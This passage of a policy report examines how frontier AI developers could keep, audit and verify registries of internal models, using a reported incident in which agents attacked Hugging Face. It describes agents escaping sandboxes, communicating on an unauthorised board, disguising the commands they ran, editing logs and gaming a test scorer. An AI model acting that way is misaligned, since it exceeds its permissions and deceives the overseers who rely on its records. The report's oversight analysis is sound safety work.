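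His allegations are still about internal use. He accuses OpenAI of removing safeguards from models during training and experiments, missing signs that agents had escaped, and failing to follow its own policies. The last accusation resembles SB 53's requirement that developers follow their published frameworks. The older laws may have an advantage because they let the state seek more than civil penalties. It wants court orders to change how OpenAI works, and repayment of profits. The civil penalties are modest, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, though courts can count violations in other ways.

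The dispute over information bears more directly on a registry. Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena around the end of September. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) described it as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks. He didn't have to prove that SB 53 covered a particular model before asking for information, so the circular problem Kwon and Casper describe did not completely block him. But he had a reason to investigate only because the agents had attacked another company. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

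Bonta says the replies to his subpoenas consisted of public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI denies obstructing him. It says it has briefed his office several times and has found no other incident as severe (Detrow and Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The state disputes that assessment, citing an agent that broke into an Australian government health statistics portal in June.

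Outsiders still don't know exactly which models took part in the July attack. OpenAI has identified GPT-5.6 and "an even more capable pre-release model", according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). An accurate registry entry would give investigators the second model's hash, its safeguards and the date its internal use began. They could then ask for its test results and its other runs. They would also need the agents' logs to reconstruct the attack.

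The state may get some of this through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's records. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Detrow and Myrow that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow, who covers Silicon Valley lawsuits, cautioned that this depends on the case not settling before trial.

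## How an auditor would test a registry for false and missing entries

Unlike California's investigators, who are working back from an attack to the models behind it, an auditor testing a registry would usually have only the registry and the company's other records to work from. The auditor would check the registry's entries against the company's systems to find false entries, then check the systems against the registry to find missing ones.

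Financial auditors need different evidence to test existence, meaning that a recorded item is real, and completeness, meaning that nothing is missing from the record. Open Exam Prep's *21.1 Audit Sampling Risk and Sample Design*, a study guide for American accountants, explains that an auditor checks that sales happened by starting with the recorded sales, but looks for unrecorded debts by starting with deliveries that match no invoice and payments made after the period ended. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American listed companies, warns that confirming the customer debts on a company's books can't be relied on to reveal debts missing from them. Likewise, if a developer runs 20 models and lists 16, an auditor could check all 16 entries perfectly and never find the other four.

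To check the entry for a helpful-only variant, for example, the auditor computes the hashes of the file at the recorded location and the copy on the servers, and compares both with the hash in the entry. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar check that the version a company tested for safety is the one it deployed. Since a hash doesn't show which filters are switched on, the auditor also sends the running model some requests that, according to the entry, it should refuse or answer. The auditor then compares the listed users with the accounts that can reach the model, and reads the logs of a few runs to see whether the work matches the recorded purpose.

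To find missing entries, the auditor picks a running job, a stored weight file or an access grant, works out which model it involves, and looks for that model in the registry. The auditor has to choose these items, because staff asked for examples would naturally pick ones involving models they know about.

### Five records to start from

Developers already need several kinds of records to run and pay for their computers, and an auditor could select items from any of these records.

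| Record | What the auditor could select | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler, which assigns work to machines | Jobs, with their owners, machines and times | Work on machines outside the scheduler; often, which weights a job loaded |
| Inference gateway, which passes requests to running models | Models in use, their users and the volume of requests | Models that staff load directly onto a machine |
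| Weight storage | Saved files, with their sizes and dates | Copies on other disks; what anyone uses a file for |
| Identity system | People and agents with permission to reach a model | Who is behind a shared account; whether anyone used the permission |
| Cloud bill | Rented machines and hours | What ran on them; the company's own data centres |

The gateway is the easiest of these to check but probably the least likely to reveal a missing model, because someone has already set up each model behind it as an official service. It can still reveal a false entry, because staff may reach a model through a name such as "research-assistant", and an engineer can point that name at a different file overnight.

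The scheduler is a better place to look for work that bypasses official services. But one job can run for a month while an engineer loads ten models in turn, so the auditor also needs a log of the files each job opened.

An auditor can search weight storage to find models that nobody is running, which matters if the worry is theft. Software can hash every stored file and list those with no match in the registry, so the auditor doesn't need to sample. The search has to include small files, or it will miss adapters, which can turn a registered model into a helpful-only one.

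The identity system may point to a model indirectly. If 12 people have permission to read a storage folder that no registry entry mentions, the auditor should ask what is in it.

The cloud bill is the only one of the five that another company writes, so the developer can't secretly edit it, but it shows little more than totals. A developer that rents 10,000 chips for 30 days pays for 7.2 million chip-hours. If its scheduler accounts for 6.7 million, the missing 500,000 equal a month's capacity of nearly 700 chips. Those chips may have been idle, under repair, or running an unlisted model.

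### How many jobs to check

Matching stored files takes little work, but working out what a job did may require a person to read its logs. The auditor would therefore sample the jobs. PCAOB's *AS 2315* defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to less than 100% of the items to evaluate the whole.

Suppose a share *p* of all jobs uses unregistered models. A single random draw misses them with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

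1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one job that uses an unregistered model, the auditor must draw at least *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) jobs, where *p* is the share of jobs that use unregistered models. That means 299 draws if the share is 1% and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. For small shares, *n* is close to 3 / *p*.

If none of the 299 agent runs in a random sample used an unregistered model, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all runs did. On a platform with 720,000 runs a day, nearly 7,200 a day could still be using unregistered models.

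How the auditor draws the sample also matters. Suppose a company runs 100,000 jobs in a month, and one of them is an unregistered training run that uses 2% of the company's computing time. A random sample of 299 jobs has only a 0.3% chance of including it. If the auditor instead draws random chip-hours and looks up the job using each one, 149 draws have a 95% chance of finding it. Financial auditors similarly give large invoices a greater chance of selection. But drawing chip-hours would almost never catch a small helpful-only model that a few people use occasionally, so the auditor should take both kinds of sample.

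A tip from one engineer about where to look could save an auditor a lot of sampling. Suppose the company has 50 equally busy clusters of machines, and 0.1% of all jobs use unregistered models, all on one cluster. Those jobs make up 5% of that cluster's jobs, so 59 draws from it are enough. An auditor who doesn't know which cluster it is would have to take 59 draws from each, or 2,950 in total, which is hardly better than sampling the whole company.

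The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every unregistered model in the sample. PCAOB guidance treats failures of recognition as a separate risk, which a bigger sample doesn't remove. If mislabelled logs hid half of the unregistered jobs from the auditor, the auditor would need 598 draws instead of 299. The developer might also edit the selected records before handing them over. To guard against this, the auditor could ask for a hash of the complete log before choosing any jobs, since any later edit would change the hash.

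### Jobs that never reach the records

The calculation applies only to the records the auditor samples from. The Australian Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB) requires auditors to choose a sample so that every item in the population has a chance of selection, and an earlier version of the PCAOB standard contains much the same rule. An auditor who samples from the log cannot select a job that is missing from it.

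Suppose a company runs a million jobs, and 20,000 of them use unregistered models on a research cluster that sends nothing to the central log. If the log were complete, a random sample of 149 jobs would probably include at least one of the 20,000. Because the log is incomplete, the auditor could examine all 980,000 logged jobs and find none of them. The gap could be innocent, since engineers may not have connected a new cluster yet. But someone who deliberately keeps a model out of the registry also has a strong reason to keep its jobs out of the log.

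Deletion creates the same problem more gradually. Under the old PCAOB text, an auditor should ideally be able to select items from the entire period under audit. If a developer deletes job logs after 30 days, an annual audit can sample logs only from the last month. In a made-up audit report that Gomez and colleagues present, a company's standard retention rules had purged key data before anyone investigated an incident.

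An auditor can compare two logs to estimate how many models are missing from both. Suppose the gateway log lists 200 different models and the storage system's log of opened files lists 180, with 150 appearing in both, which makes 230 different models in all. If appearing in one log had no bearing on appearing in the other, the best estimate of the true total would be 200 × 180 / 150 = 240, so about ten models would be missing from both. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by tagging one catch and counting the tagged fish in the next. But anyone who hides a model from one log will probably hide it from the other, so the true number missing may be well above ten.

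The auditor could also test the company's own checks. Gomez and colleagues distinguish a control that is well designed from one that works in practice. To test whether the checks work in practice, the auditor could have a trusted engineer start 20 harmless unregistered models by different routes. If the company noticed 17, the routes used for the other three would show how real models could go undetected. These methods work well for catching careless errors, but if the company were determined to deceive, the auditor would need evidence that the company doesn't control, such as measurements from the chips themselves.

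### Who would do the testing

The auditor could be an internal audit function, a team within the company that evaluates its risk management and reports to the board instead of the executives. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) explains that part-time board members depend on executives for information and may hear only what the executives think the board wants to hear. Internal audit tells the board how far to trust that information. For a registry, engineers might maintain the entries and a safety team might review them, while internal audit would run the two-way test and report the result to the board.

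Internal auditors could examine sensitive systems without taking data outside the company, and would know which teams tend to improvise. Schuett also suggests they could receive reports from whistleblowers, who might be more willing to approach someone independent of management. An engineer who knew about an unlisted model could tell them where to find it.

Schuett acknowledges that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, and that few people understand both auditing and frontier AI. He therefore considers outside auditors an important complement to internal ones. When he wrote, no frontier developer appeared to have an internal audit function, based on public information.

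Gomez and colleagues describe three ways a developer could set up an audit function: hire its own team, pay an outside firm to do everything, or keep a chief auditor who brings in specialists. They favour the third for its flexibility, partly because the company can restrict its most sensitive material to its own staff. The auditors would begin by drawing up an "audit universe", an inventory of everything they might audit. The paper's examples are processes such as incident response and post-deployment monitoring, and a model registry would belong on the list too. Like a registry, the inventory could have missing entries, and if it omitted internal models, nobody would schedule a test of them.

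Outside auditors have more credibility than internal ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that internal audit isn't independent enough to provide credible assurance by itself. It proposes that private organisations audit whole companies, because a company might control its flagship model well while a riskier internal model escapes attention, an error the paper calls "portfolio blindness". But outside auditors work under contract and can't force a company to open a computing cluster that the contract excludes.

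A government inspector could have that power if a law granted it, and could arrive without notice. Brundage and colleagues don't want to rely entirely on governments for technical expertise, capacity and speed, but they think some government involvement is probably necessary for the most demanding audits. Internal and external checks can be combined. Internal auditors could test the registry every month, and an outside auditor or inspector could repeat part of the test and look for clusters the internal auditors had missed.

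### How much access would be enough

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much an auditor sees and how much the auditor takes on trust. Their cost figures are loose estimates, and their dates for the two highest levels assume significant investment soon after January 2026.

| Level | Typical access | Hidden models and training runs | Cost | Expected readiness |
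|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Requests to several versions of a model; written statements from the company | Can't detect them | $300,000–$600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2 | Some model internals; samples of logs; records of computing use; staff interviews | Can't detect them | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | All models, processes and decisions; detailed logs; continuous monitoring | Can detect major training runs, with adequate compute accounting | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
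| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident logs throughout; hardware checks; short-notice inspections | Can detect even fairly small training runs and jobs that use a model | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say an auditor can't detect undisclosed systems or training runs at either level. The audits they recommend for now could therefore confirm much of what a registry contains, but not that it is complete.

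This assessment is perhaps a little harsh on AAL-2. An auditor at that level has samples of training and testing logs, and might well find a model that someone forgot to register. Brundage and colleagues say that such an audit can detect sloppiness in the areas it examines. It can't rule out concealment or problems in unsampled areas, because the auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone and that the sample is representative.

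Even AAL-3 may be too weak to detect unregistered model variants. Its sample conclusion rules out undisclosed training runs above an agreed threshold, but removing a model's refusals takes so little training that it could fall far below any practical threshold. Only the description of AAL-4 specifically includes "shadow systems with safeguards removed", and the paper that defines the levels described AAL-4 as infeasible at the time.

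*Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests ways to catch omissions, such as randomly sampling logs and lineage records, comparing public documents with private ones, and rewarding whistleblowers. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. In a registry test, an auditor who was refused access to a cluster would report that they couldn't confirm the registry was complete, rather than leave that cluster out of the calculation.

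*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separately proposes three levels of access with similar labels, but only for outsiders testing what a particular model can do. At AL1, testers can send requests to the model, its checkpoints and its helpful-only variants, and can switch filters off. AL2 adds fine-tuning and access to some of the model's internal calculations. AL3 adds full access to those calculations, along with detailed information about training data, internal test reports and the rules on employee access.

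None of the three levels includes a list of the developer's other models, so testers with AL3 access could know almost everything about one model and not know that a more capable one existed. That is reasonable for a scheme about evaluating models the developer has already presented. But an auditor checking a registry for omissions also needs broad access to the company, and would learn more from the scheduler's complete log than from any single model's weights.

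### Independence, secrecy and timing

An outside auditor still has a reason to please the company that pays it. Brundage and colleagues say that payment must not depend on the audit's result, but they accept that an auditor may still fear losing future work. They want lead auditors to hold no direct shares in the company, and they want a waiting period before anyone moves between the company and its auditor. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

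Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to avoid depending on one client, which is difficult in such a small industry. In other fields, the usual warning level is 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees coming from one client. An auditor whose only clients were six frontier developers, each paying the same, would get almost 17% of its fees from each. They suggest that AI auditors may need a higher limit or other kinds of clients.

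Developers may object that wider access threatens their secrets. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on evaluations, acknowledge that an evaluator who works for several developers, for example, could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. They note that other industries manage similar risks with temporary accounts, document rooms on the company's premises, records of everything an evaluator opens, and confidentiality agreements. They conclude that companies can probably reduce the risks enough, though some of the more sophisticated privacy tools aren't yet efficient enough for large-scale use.

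Most of a registry test uses hashes, times and account names, and doesn't require the auditor to see the weights. These records become sensitive when combined, because together they would show where every model is and who can copy it. A company could split them among several auditors, but then nobody might notice that a storage record given to one auditor had no matching job in the records given to another. It would be safer to let a small team see everything on the company's premises and take away only its results.

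Another objection is that audits could delay releases and take up staff time. Schuett thinks internal audit might have held up GPT-4 by weeks or months if it had found serious flaws in OpenAI's risk assessment. He argues that such a delay can be in a company's interest, and points out that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after Google's Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. The objection is weaker for a registry test, because most of it can run on existing logs while engineers keep working. Staff would spend time mainly on mismatches, since someone has to explain each one, and many will turn out to be entries made a day late.

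How often an auditor needs to test the registry depends partly on how long the company keeps its logs. If staff use an unregistered model for two weeks, an auditor who looks at the running systems on one random day a year has about a 4% chance of catching it. With a full year of logs, the auditor could find it at the annual audit, but perhaps 11 months after the work ended. Gomez and colleagues treat annual audits as the professional baseline and suggest continuous, automated auditing for technical controls that change quickly. Brundage and colleagues also recommend continuous monitoring for fast-changing systems, with reviews after major events and a deeper examination once or twice a year.

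Each day, software could check every stored file and gateway model against the registry, and an auditor could examine 100 random jobs. After 30 days the auditor would have examined 3,000 jobs, slightly more than the 2,995 needed to detect a problem affecting a steady 0.1% of jobs. Gomez and colleagues warn that automated audit tools need auditing too. The annual examination could concentrate on those tools, especially on whether every cluster sends its jobs to the log.

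## How registries kept by the developer fail

The developer writes the registry, runs the computers and stores the logs, so even a careful auditor may be working from bad records. The developer may hide a model, call a working system an experiment, or record changes too late. The people who keep the registry may not know what colleagues and agents are running. A person or program may also change an accurate record afterwards. A remedy for one of these failures often does nothing to prevent the others. Personal liability, for example, may deter an executive from hiding a model, but it doesn't help an executive find out about a model that nobody reported.

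### Concealment and the lesson from Iraq

A developer conceals a model when it knowingly leaves out a required entry. It might want to protect a breakthrough, avoid a pause, or use a model in a way its own policy forbids. More hashes and signatures on the other entries wouldn't help, since none of those entries describes the missing model.

Nuclear inspectors had the same problem in Iraq. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required Iraq to declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In the 1980s, inspectors regularly checked the declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre and found nothing wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, a Security Council resolution gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered that Iraq had been secretly developing several ways to enrich uranium. Some of that work had taken place at Tuwaitha, near the buildings that inspectors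 visited.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which states can add to their existing agreements. Besides nuclear material, a state that adopts it must declare fuel-cycle research that uses no such material, every building on a nuclear site, and the manufacture of key equipment. Inspectors can usually visit a location at 24 hours' notice, and can take samples to look for traces of undeclared work. The agency can then draw a conclusion about the whole state, not just the material it declared. But that conclusion depends on finding no sign of undeclared activity, which is weaker than proof that there was none.

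The best remedy for concealment in a registry is for the developer to declare every cluster, storage system and cloud account where a model could run, including those it describes as empty, and for an inspector to choose which to visit. The inspector could then check a supposedly idle cluster without needing a registry entry to start from.

AI models are harder for inspectors to track than uranium. Uranium has weight, so inspectors can compare how much entered a plant with how much left, and enriching it leaves particles that are hard to clean up. An employee can copy a model, leave the original intact, and delete the copy a day later. Inspections are easier to impose on AI companies, because a legislature can require them, while states choose whether to join the protocol. Iraq is also better evidence that checks on declared items can miss a hidden programme than that routine inspections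 would find one, because exposing its programme took a war and exceptional powers.

### Calling a working system an experiment

A team can misclassify a model without hiding anything, because the label "research" can be partly accurate. Kwon and Casper point out that a model can move from experimental use to operational reliance without any moment that clearly counts as deployment. For example, a team might try a model on ten coding tasks, then a hundred, and after a month rely on it for everyday work.

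The two models in the Hugging Face attack were taking a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's technical report on the incident calls the more active one a research prototype that the company didn't intend to release. A few staff also used it for internal research, so a registry of models doing real work would include it. The same registry would omit an equally capable model with the same tools if that model had only ever taken tests. The registry should therefore also include any model under test that can run code or use tools.

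The best remedy is to make the duty to register a model depend on events that software can observe, such as a server loading a weight file or a platform giving a model permission to run commands. Teams could still mark a model as an "experiment" in a field of its entry, but they would have to register it. The label could also expire after, say, two weeks unless someone renewed it and gave a reason. Teams might renew it automatically, but an auditor could easily find an "experiment" that had been renewed nine times and had 400 users.

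### Entries that lag behind changes

Developers usually record changes late because they treat the registry as paperwork to finish after the real work. If they update it every Friday, a change appears three and a half days late on average. With quarterly updates, the average delay is about 45 days. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so a model could start running, take part in an attack of that length and stop between two weekly updates.

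*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reviews guidance on audit trails for AI agents and reports that the guidance emphasizes recording each event when it happens, instead of reconstructing the record at the end of the work. The strictest way to apply this to a registry would be a server that refuses to load any weight file whose hash has no entry. Software could write a minimal entry in seconds, so a researcher could still try ten variants in an afternoon. The company would need an override so that research could continue when the registry was down. The auditor should look closely at each use of the override, because staff in a hurry will learn to use it.

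A developer can record a problem promptly and still be slow to disclose it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model posted its benchmark results on GitHub against instructions, and that the company appears to have waited at least ten weeks to tell the public. OpenAI had logged instances of the model's misbehaviour and withdrawn the model until it could improve the safeguards. An auditor with access to dated records could have learned of the problem in the meantime.

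### Models the keepers don't know about

A large company can know something in one department and not in another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team saw agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet in late May. In late June, responders traced an alert to similar activity, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the response leaders didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

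A registry has the same weakness if its keepers rely on each team to report what it is running. Agents make this worse because an agent can start a model without any person deciding that it should, and even the employee who gave the agent its task may not know. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also examined leading open-source AI projects and found that code output had grown while reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. They didn't examine the big developers' private code, and fewer comments could partly mean better code, but the finding fits what those developers' staff describe.

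Hadfield and her co-authors suggest that an independent auditor choose an important piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the work would pause until they could. An auditor could test a registry entry the same way, by asking its named owner what the model is doing this week and which agents use it. An owner who doesn't know has probably approved an entry that another person or an agent wrote.

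That test works only for models already in the registry. To find the others, the developer has to search its own systems continuously and report any unregistered model it finds running to someone outside the team that started it. Automatic discovery is therefore the best remedy when a developer doesn't know which models it is running, and questioning the owners is a useful supplement.

### What banks' model inventories show

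Banks have kept lists of their models for years. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It mostly covered statistical models, such as those that estimate whether borrowers will repay. The regulators asked banks to put a specific party in charge of a firm-wide inventory of models in use, in development or recently retired, and expected internal auditors to assess whether it was accurate and complete.

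On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which describes a comprehensive inventory as "common industry practice" but doesn't require one. It also says that supervisors won't criticise a bank for not following the guidance, though they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the regulators also withdrew the model risk booklet from the handbook that bank examiners use.

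This history is good evidence that a large organisation can keep a list across many departments, but not that the list will be complete, because neither the old guidance nor the new includes any figure for models that banks left out.

Under the revised guidance, a bank may decide that a model is immaterial and give it little attention, but it still identifies the model and watches for changes that could make it important. A developer could usefully do the same by listing every model and examining only the riskiest closely. The guidance is less helpful on classification, because it excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules, which gives a team that wants to avoid scrutiny a reason to describe its model as a spreadsheet.

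Banking differs from AI development in that bank models usually feed decisions that someone can identify, such as whether to make a loan, and are generally validated before first use. A frontier developer may create several model variants in a day and discard most of them. A credit model also can't start another model or edit the inventory. The revised guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, so a bank could follow it exactly and still leave its AI agents out of the inventory.

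### Changing the record afterwards

An employee might rewrite an entry after an accident to show an approval that nobody gave, or delete an entry to hide a mistake. An AI system that maintains the registry could also rewrite or delete entries, perhaps while trying to tidy contradictory ones.

Agents have already tried to alter records of their own work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, covers the agents in the Hugging Face attack. In roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had made one command appear while a different one ran. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says in a summary under the same title that all the cases they saw were easily noticed tests. Agents also changed some activity logs they could reach, but the transcripts did not come from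 those logs, and the investigators saw no successful edit of the transcripts' source.

The agents were mostly trying to fool the program that scored their test, and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. This offers little reassurance about registries, because an agent that maintains one needs permission to write to it and would not have to get past any barrier to falsify it.

A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable. The usual method is a hash chain, in which the hash of each entry depends on the one before:

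*h*(*k*) = H(entry *k*, *h*(*k* − 1)).

Here H is the hash function and *h*(*k*) is the hash stored with entry *k*. In a log of 100 entries, changing entry 40 changes its hash and all 60 that follow. Someone who controls the whole log can recompute them in a moment, so the developer also has to send the latest hash to an outsider, who records when it arrived. If the developer sent *h*(100) on Monday and someone altered entry 40 on Tuesday, the recomputed *h*(100) would no longer match the outsider's copy.

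Outside timestamps also help auditors detect late entries. If the registry dates an entry 2 March, but the entry is missing from every version of the log that the outsider timestamped before 20 March, the auditor has good reason to suspect backdating. The developer needs to send hashes often, because an alteration made before the next timestamp leaves no evidence. It should also record corrections as new entries and keep the old ones. An agent could propose a correction, but a separate account that the agent can't use should add it to the log.

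Signatures, hashes and outside timestamps cannot reveal an action that the developer never recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves this by comparing two companies with identical logs, one that did nothing wrong and one that carried out a forbidden action without recording it. All of these safeguards match in both cases, so an auditor cannot tell the companies apart by checking their logs. Wrongdoing is easier to prove, because one authentic record of a forbidden action can disprove a company's claim that it took none.

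The paper also cites an experiment in which researchers inserted 28 omissions and false entries into agents' records. A hash-chained log kept by the agents' own software caught none of them, while a log kept outside that software caught all 28. This is one preprint with few cases, but the proof would lead one to expect the first result, at least for omissions. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident logging system, explicitly excludes completeness from the system's goals. The system is meant to protect the events that reach the recorder, with no guarantee that every event will.

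*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes making a log more complete by sending every external action through a single gateway that records the action before allowing it. For a registry, the gateway would be the program that loads models. An auditor would then have to check whether anything can bypass the gateway, since the log is complete only if nothing can. OpenAI designed its test environment to keep agents off the internet, but the agents got out, so a developer would have to test its gateway against the most capable model it is supposed to record.

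### The registry idea and the Hugging Face attack

The July incident is a useful test because its dates and models are now fairly well known. The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity on OpenAI's own network. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI's own alert therefore came before Hugging Face's confirmation, although California's complaint emphasises that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face.

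A perfect registry at OpenAI on 10 July would have listed the internal research model, which was about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol and trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and a version of GPT-5.6 Sol running with reduced safeguards. It would also have recorded that both were taking a hacking test. A careful reader might have questioned that combination, but no entry would have revealed the attack, because the registry would have recorded the agents' permissions and the agents exceeded them.

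| Question after the attack | A perfect registry | Activity logs |
|---|---|---|
| Which models were involved? | Every candidate, with its safeguards and owner | The internal model did most of it; GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity |
| Could the agents reach the internet? | What OpenAI had permitted | What they actually reached |
| How many agents took part? | No answer | About 1,200 used the message board; about 700 joined the attack |
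| Why did they do it? | No answer | Mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked |
| What did OpenAI have to shut down? | Every related checkpoint and variant | Which of them were running |

A registry would have helped most with the last question. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work involving that family of internal models. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model behind the attack and its derivatives. But on 29 July it shut down another checkpoint from the same family that had been receiving little traffic. Staff may have known the checkpoint existed without realising it was running, or they may have overlooked it. A complete registry linked to the company's servers would have shown them the checkpoint on the first day.

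On 19 July, agents running a third model, which was unreleased, used material left over from the earlier activity to gain administrator access to part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. This model came from the same family as GPT-6 Astra but had different post-training. A registry entry that listed it only as "Astra family" would not have distinguished it from the model that OpenAI was preparing to release.

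Better activity logs might have helped OpenAI link the intrusion at Hugging Face to its own agents sooner. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. If OpenAI had kept a searchable record of every outside service its agents contacted, someone could have searched it for Hugging Face that day. The search might have missed some of the activity because the agents used some indirect routes, but even one match would have been a reason to investigate.

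Logs can also be incomplete and hard to analyse. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered, and its datasets left out a small fraction of the relevant activity. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a fuller set of transcripts.

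A developer may also fail to read its logs in time. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what had happened, but it is plausible because some agents wrote openly in their reasoning that the attack might be outside the scope of their task.

### Certification, penalties and whistleblowers

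Technical measures can't make a company honest, so a registry law would probably also hold individuals responsible. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its financial reports, with criminal penalties for knowingly false certifications. A registry law could similarly require a senior executive to certify that the registry is complete.

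There is only indirect evidence that an executive's signature makes a company's registry more accurate. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less blindly on automation. The experiment supports personal responsibility in general, but it didn't test the effect of signatures.

Certification should work best against deliberate concealment, because an executive who signs can't later claim that the registry was someone else's job. It is much weaker against ignorance. On 5 July, an OpenAI executive could have asked the leaders of the incident response whether agents were communicating without permission and signed a false answer in good faith. A certificate would be more reliable if the head of each cluster signed for that cluster and the executive's statement listed every cluster. An auditor could then look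 for a cluster that nobody had signed for.

A fine deters concealment only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds the expected gain. If a company expects to gain $10 million from an unlisted model and sees a 10% chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed $100 million to make concealment unprofitable. At the same odds, a $1 million fine, California's maximum for a violation of SB 53, would deter concealment only when the expected gain is below $100,000. A registry law could raise the total fine by treating each day that a model goes unlisted as a separate violation for that model.

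Raising the chance of discovery would also help. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report lead-authored by Scott Singer, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to disclose evidence and giving government bodies the power to verify it. It argues that California needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. According to Transformer, a single adviser in the state's Office of Emergency Services currently reviews the developers' reports on internal use.

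Very heavy penalties can also make honest mistakes riskier to admit. If a registry keeper finds an unlisted model three weeks late and faces the same fine as someone who hid one, the safest choice may be to delete the model and say nothing. A law should therefore treat prompt corrections leniently. METR describes a similar concern that a harsh report on its own investigation could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. It took this into account while drafting and editing, but stands by its conclusions.

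Whistleblowers can reveal what the company's records omit. In California, covered employees can sue if their employer retaliates, as the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. Kwon and Casper caution that whistleblowing still depends on an insider noticing a problem, understanding its legal significance and risking their career.

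A registry would make the first two steps easier. An engineer may struggle to judge whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, but she can easily check whether the model she uses is on the list. The chance that someone reports an omission also depends on how many people know about it. If each person who knows has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 79% with 30 people and 14% with three. Real colleagues influence each other, so these numbers are only illustrative. A company that hands work to agents needs fewer people to run a secret project, so fewer people could report it.

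### A list worth stealing

A spy who obtained a complete registry would learn where every model is, who can copy it, which models the company considers most capable, and which ones lack safeguards. Transformer describes AI companies' security as lacking and says there is a real risk that outsiders could gain access to internal models. A misbehaving agent could also use the registry. The agents in July searched for credentials and shared what they found, and if they had been able to read a registry, they would have known where to look next.

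A registry that records where models are stored and who can access them would save an intruder time, even if it contains hashes and not weights. That is a real drawback, but most of this information already exists in storage systems, schedulers and lists of permissions, where a skilled intruder could collect it.

The developer's own security staff also need the list. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI moved the affected models' checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. Staff can't do that for a copy they don't know about, and they can miss one even during an emergency, as they did with the checkpoint that OpenAI shut down on 29 July.

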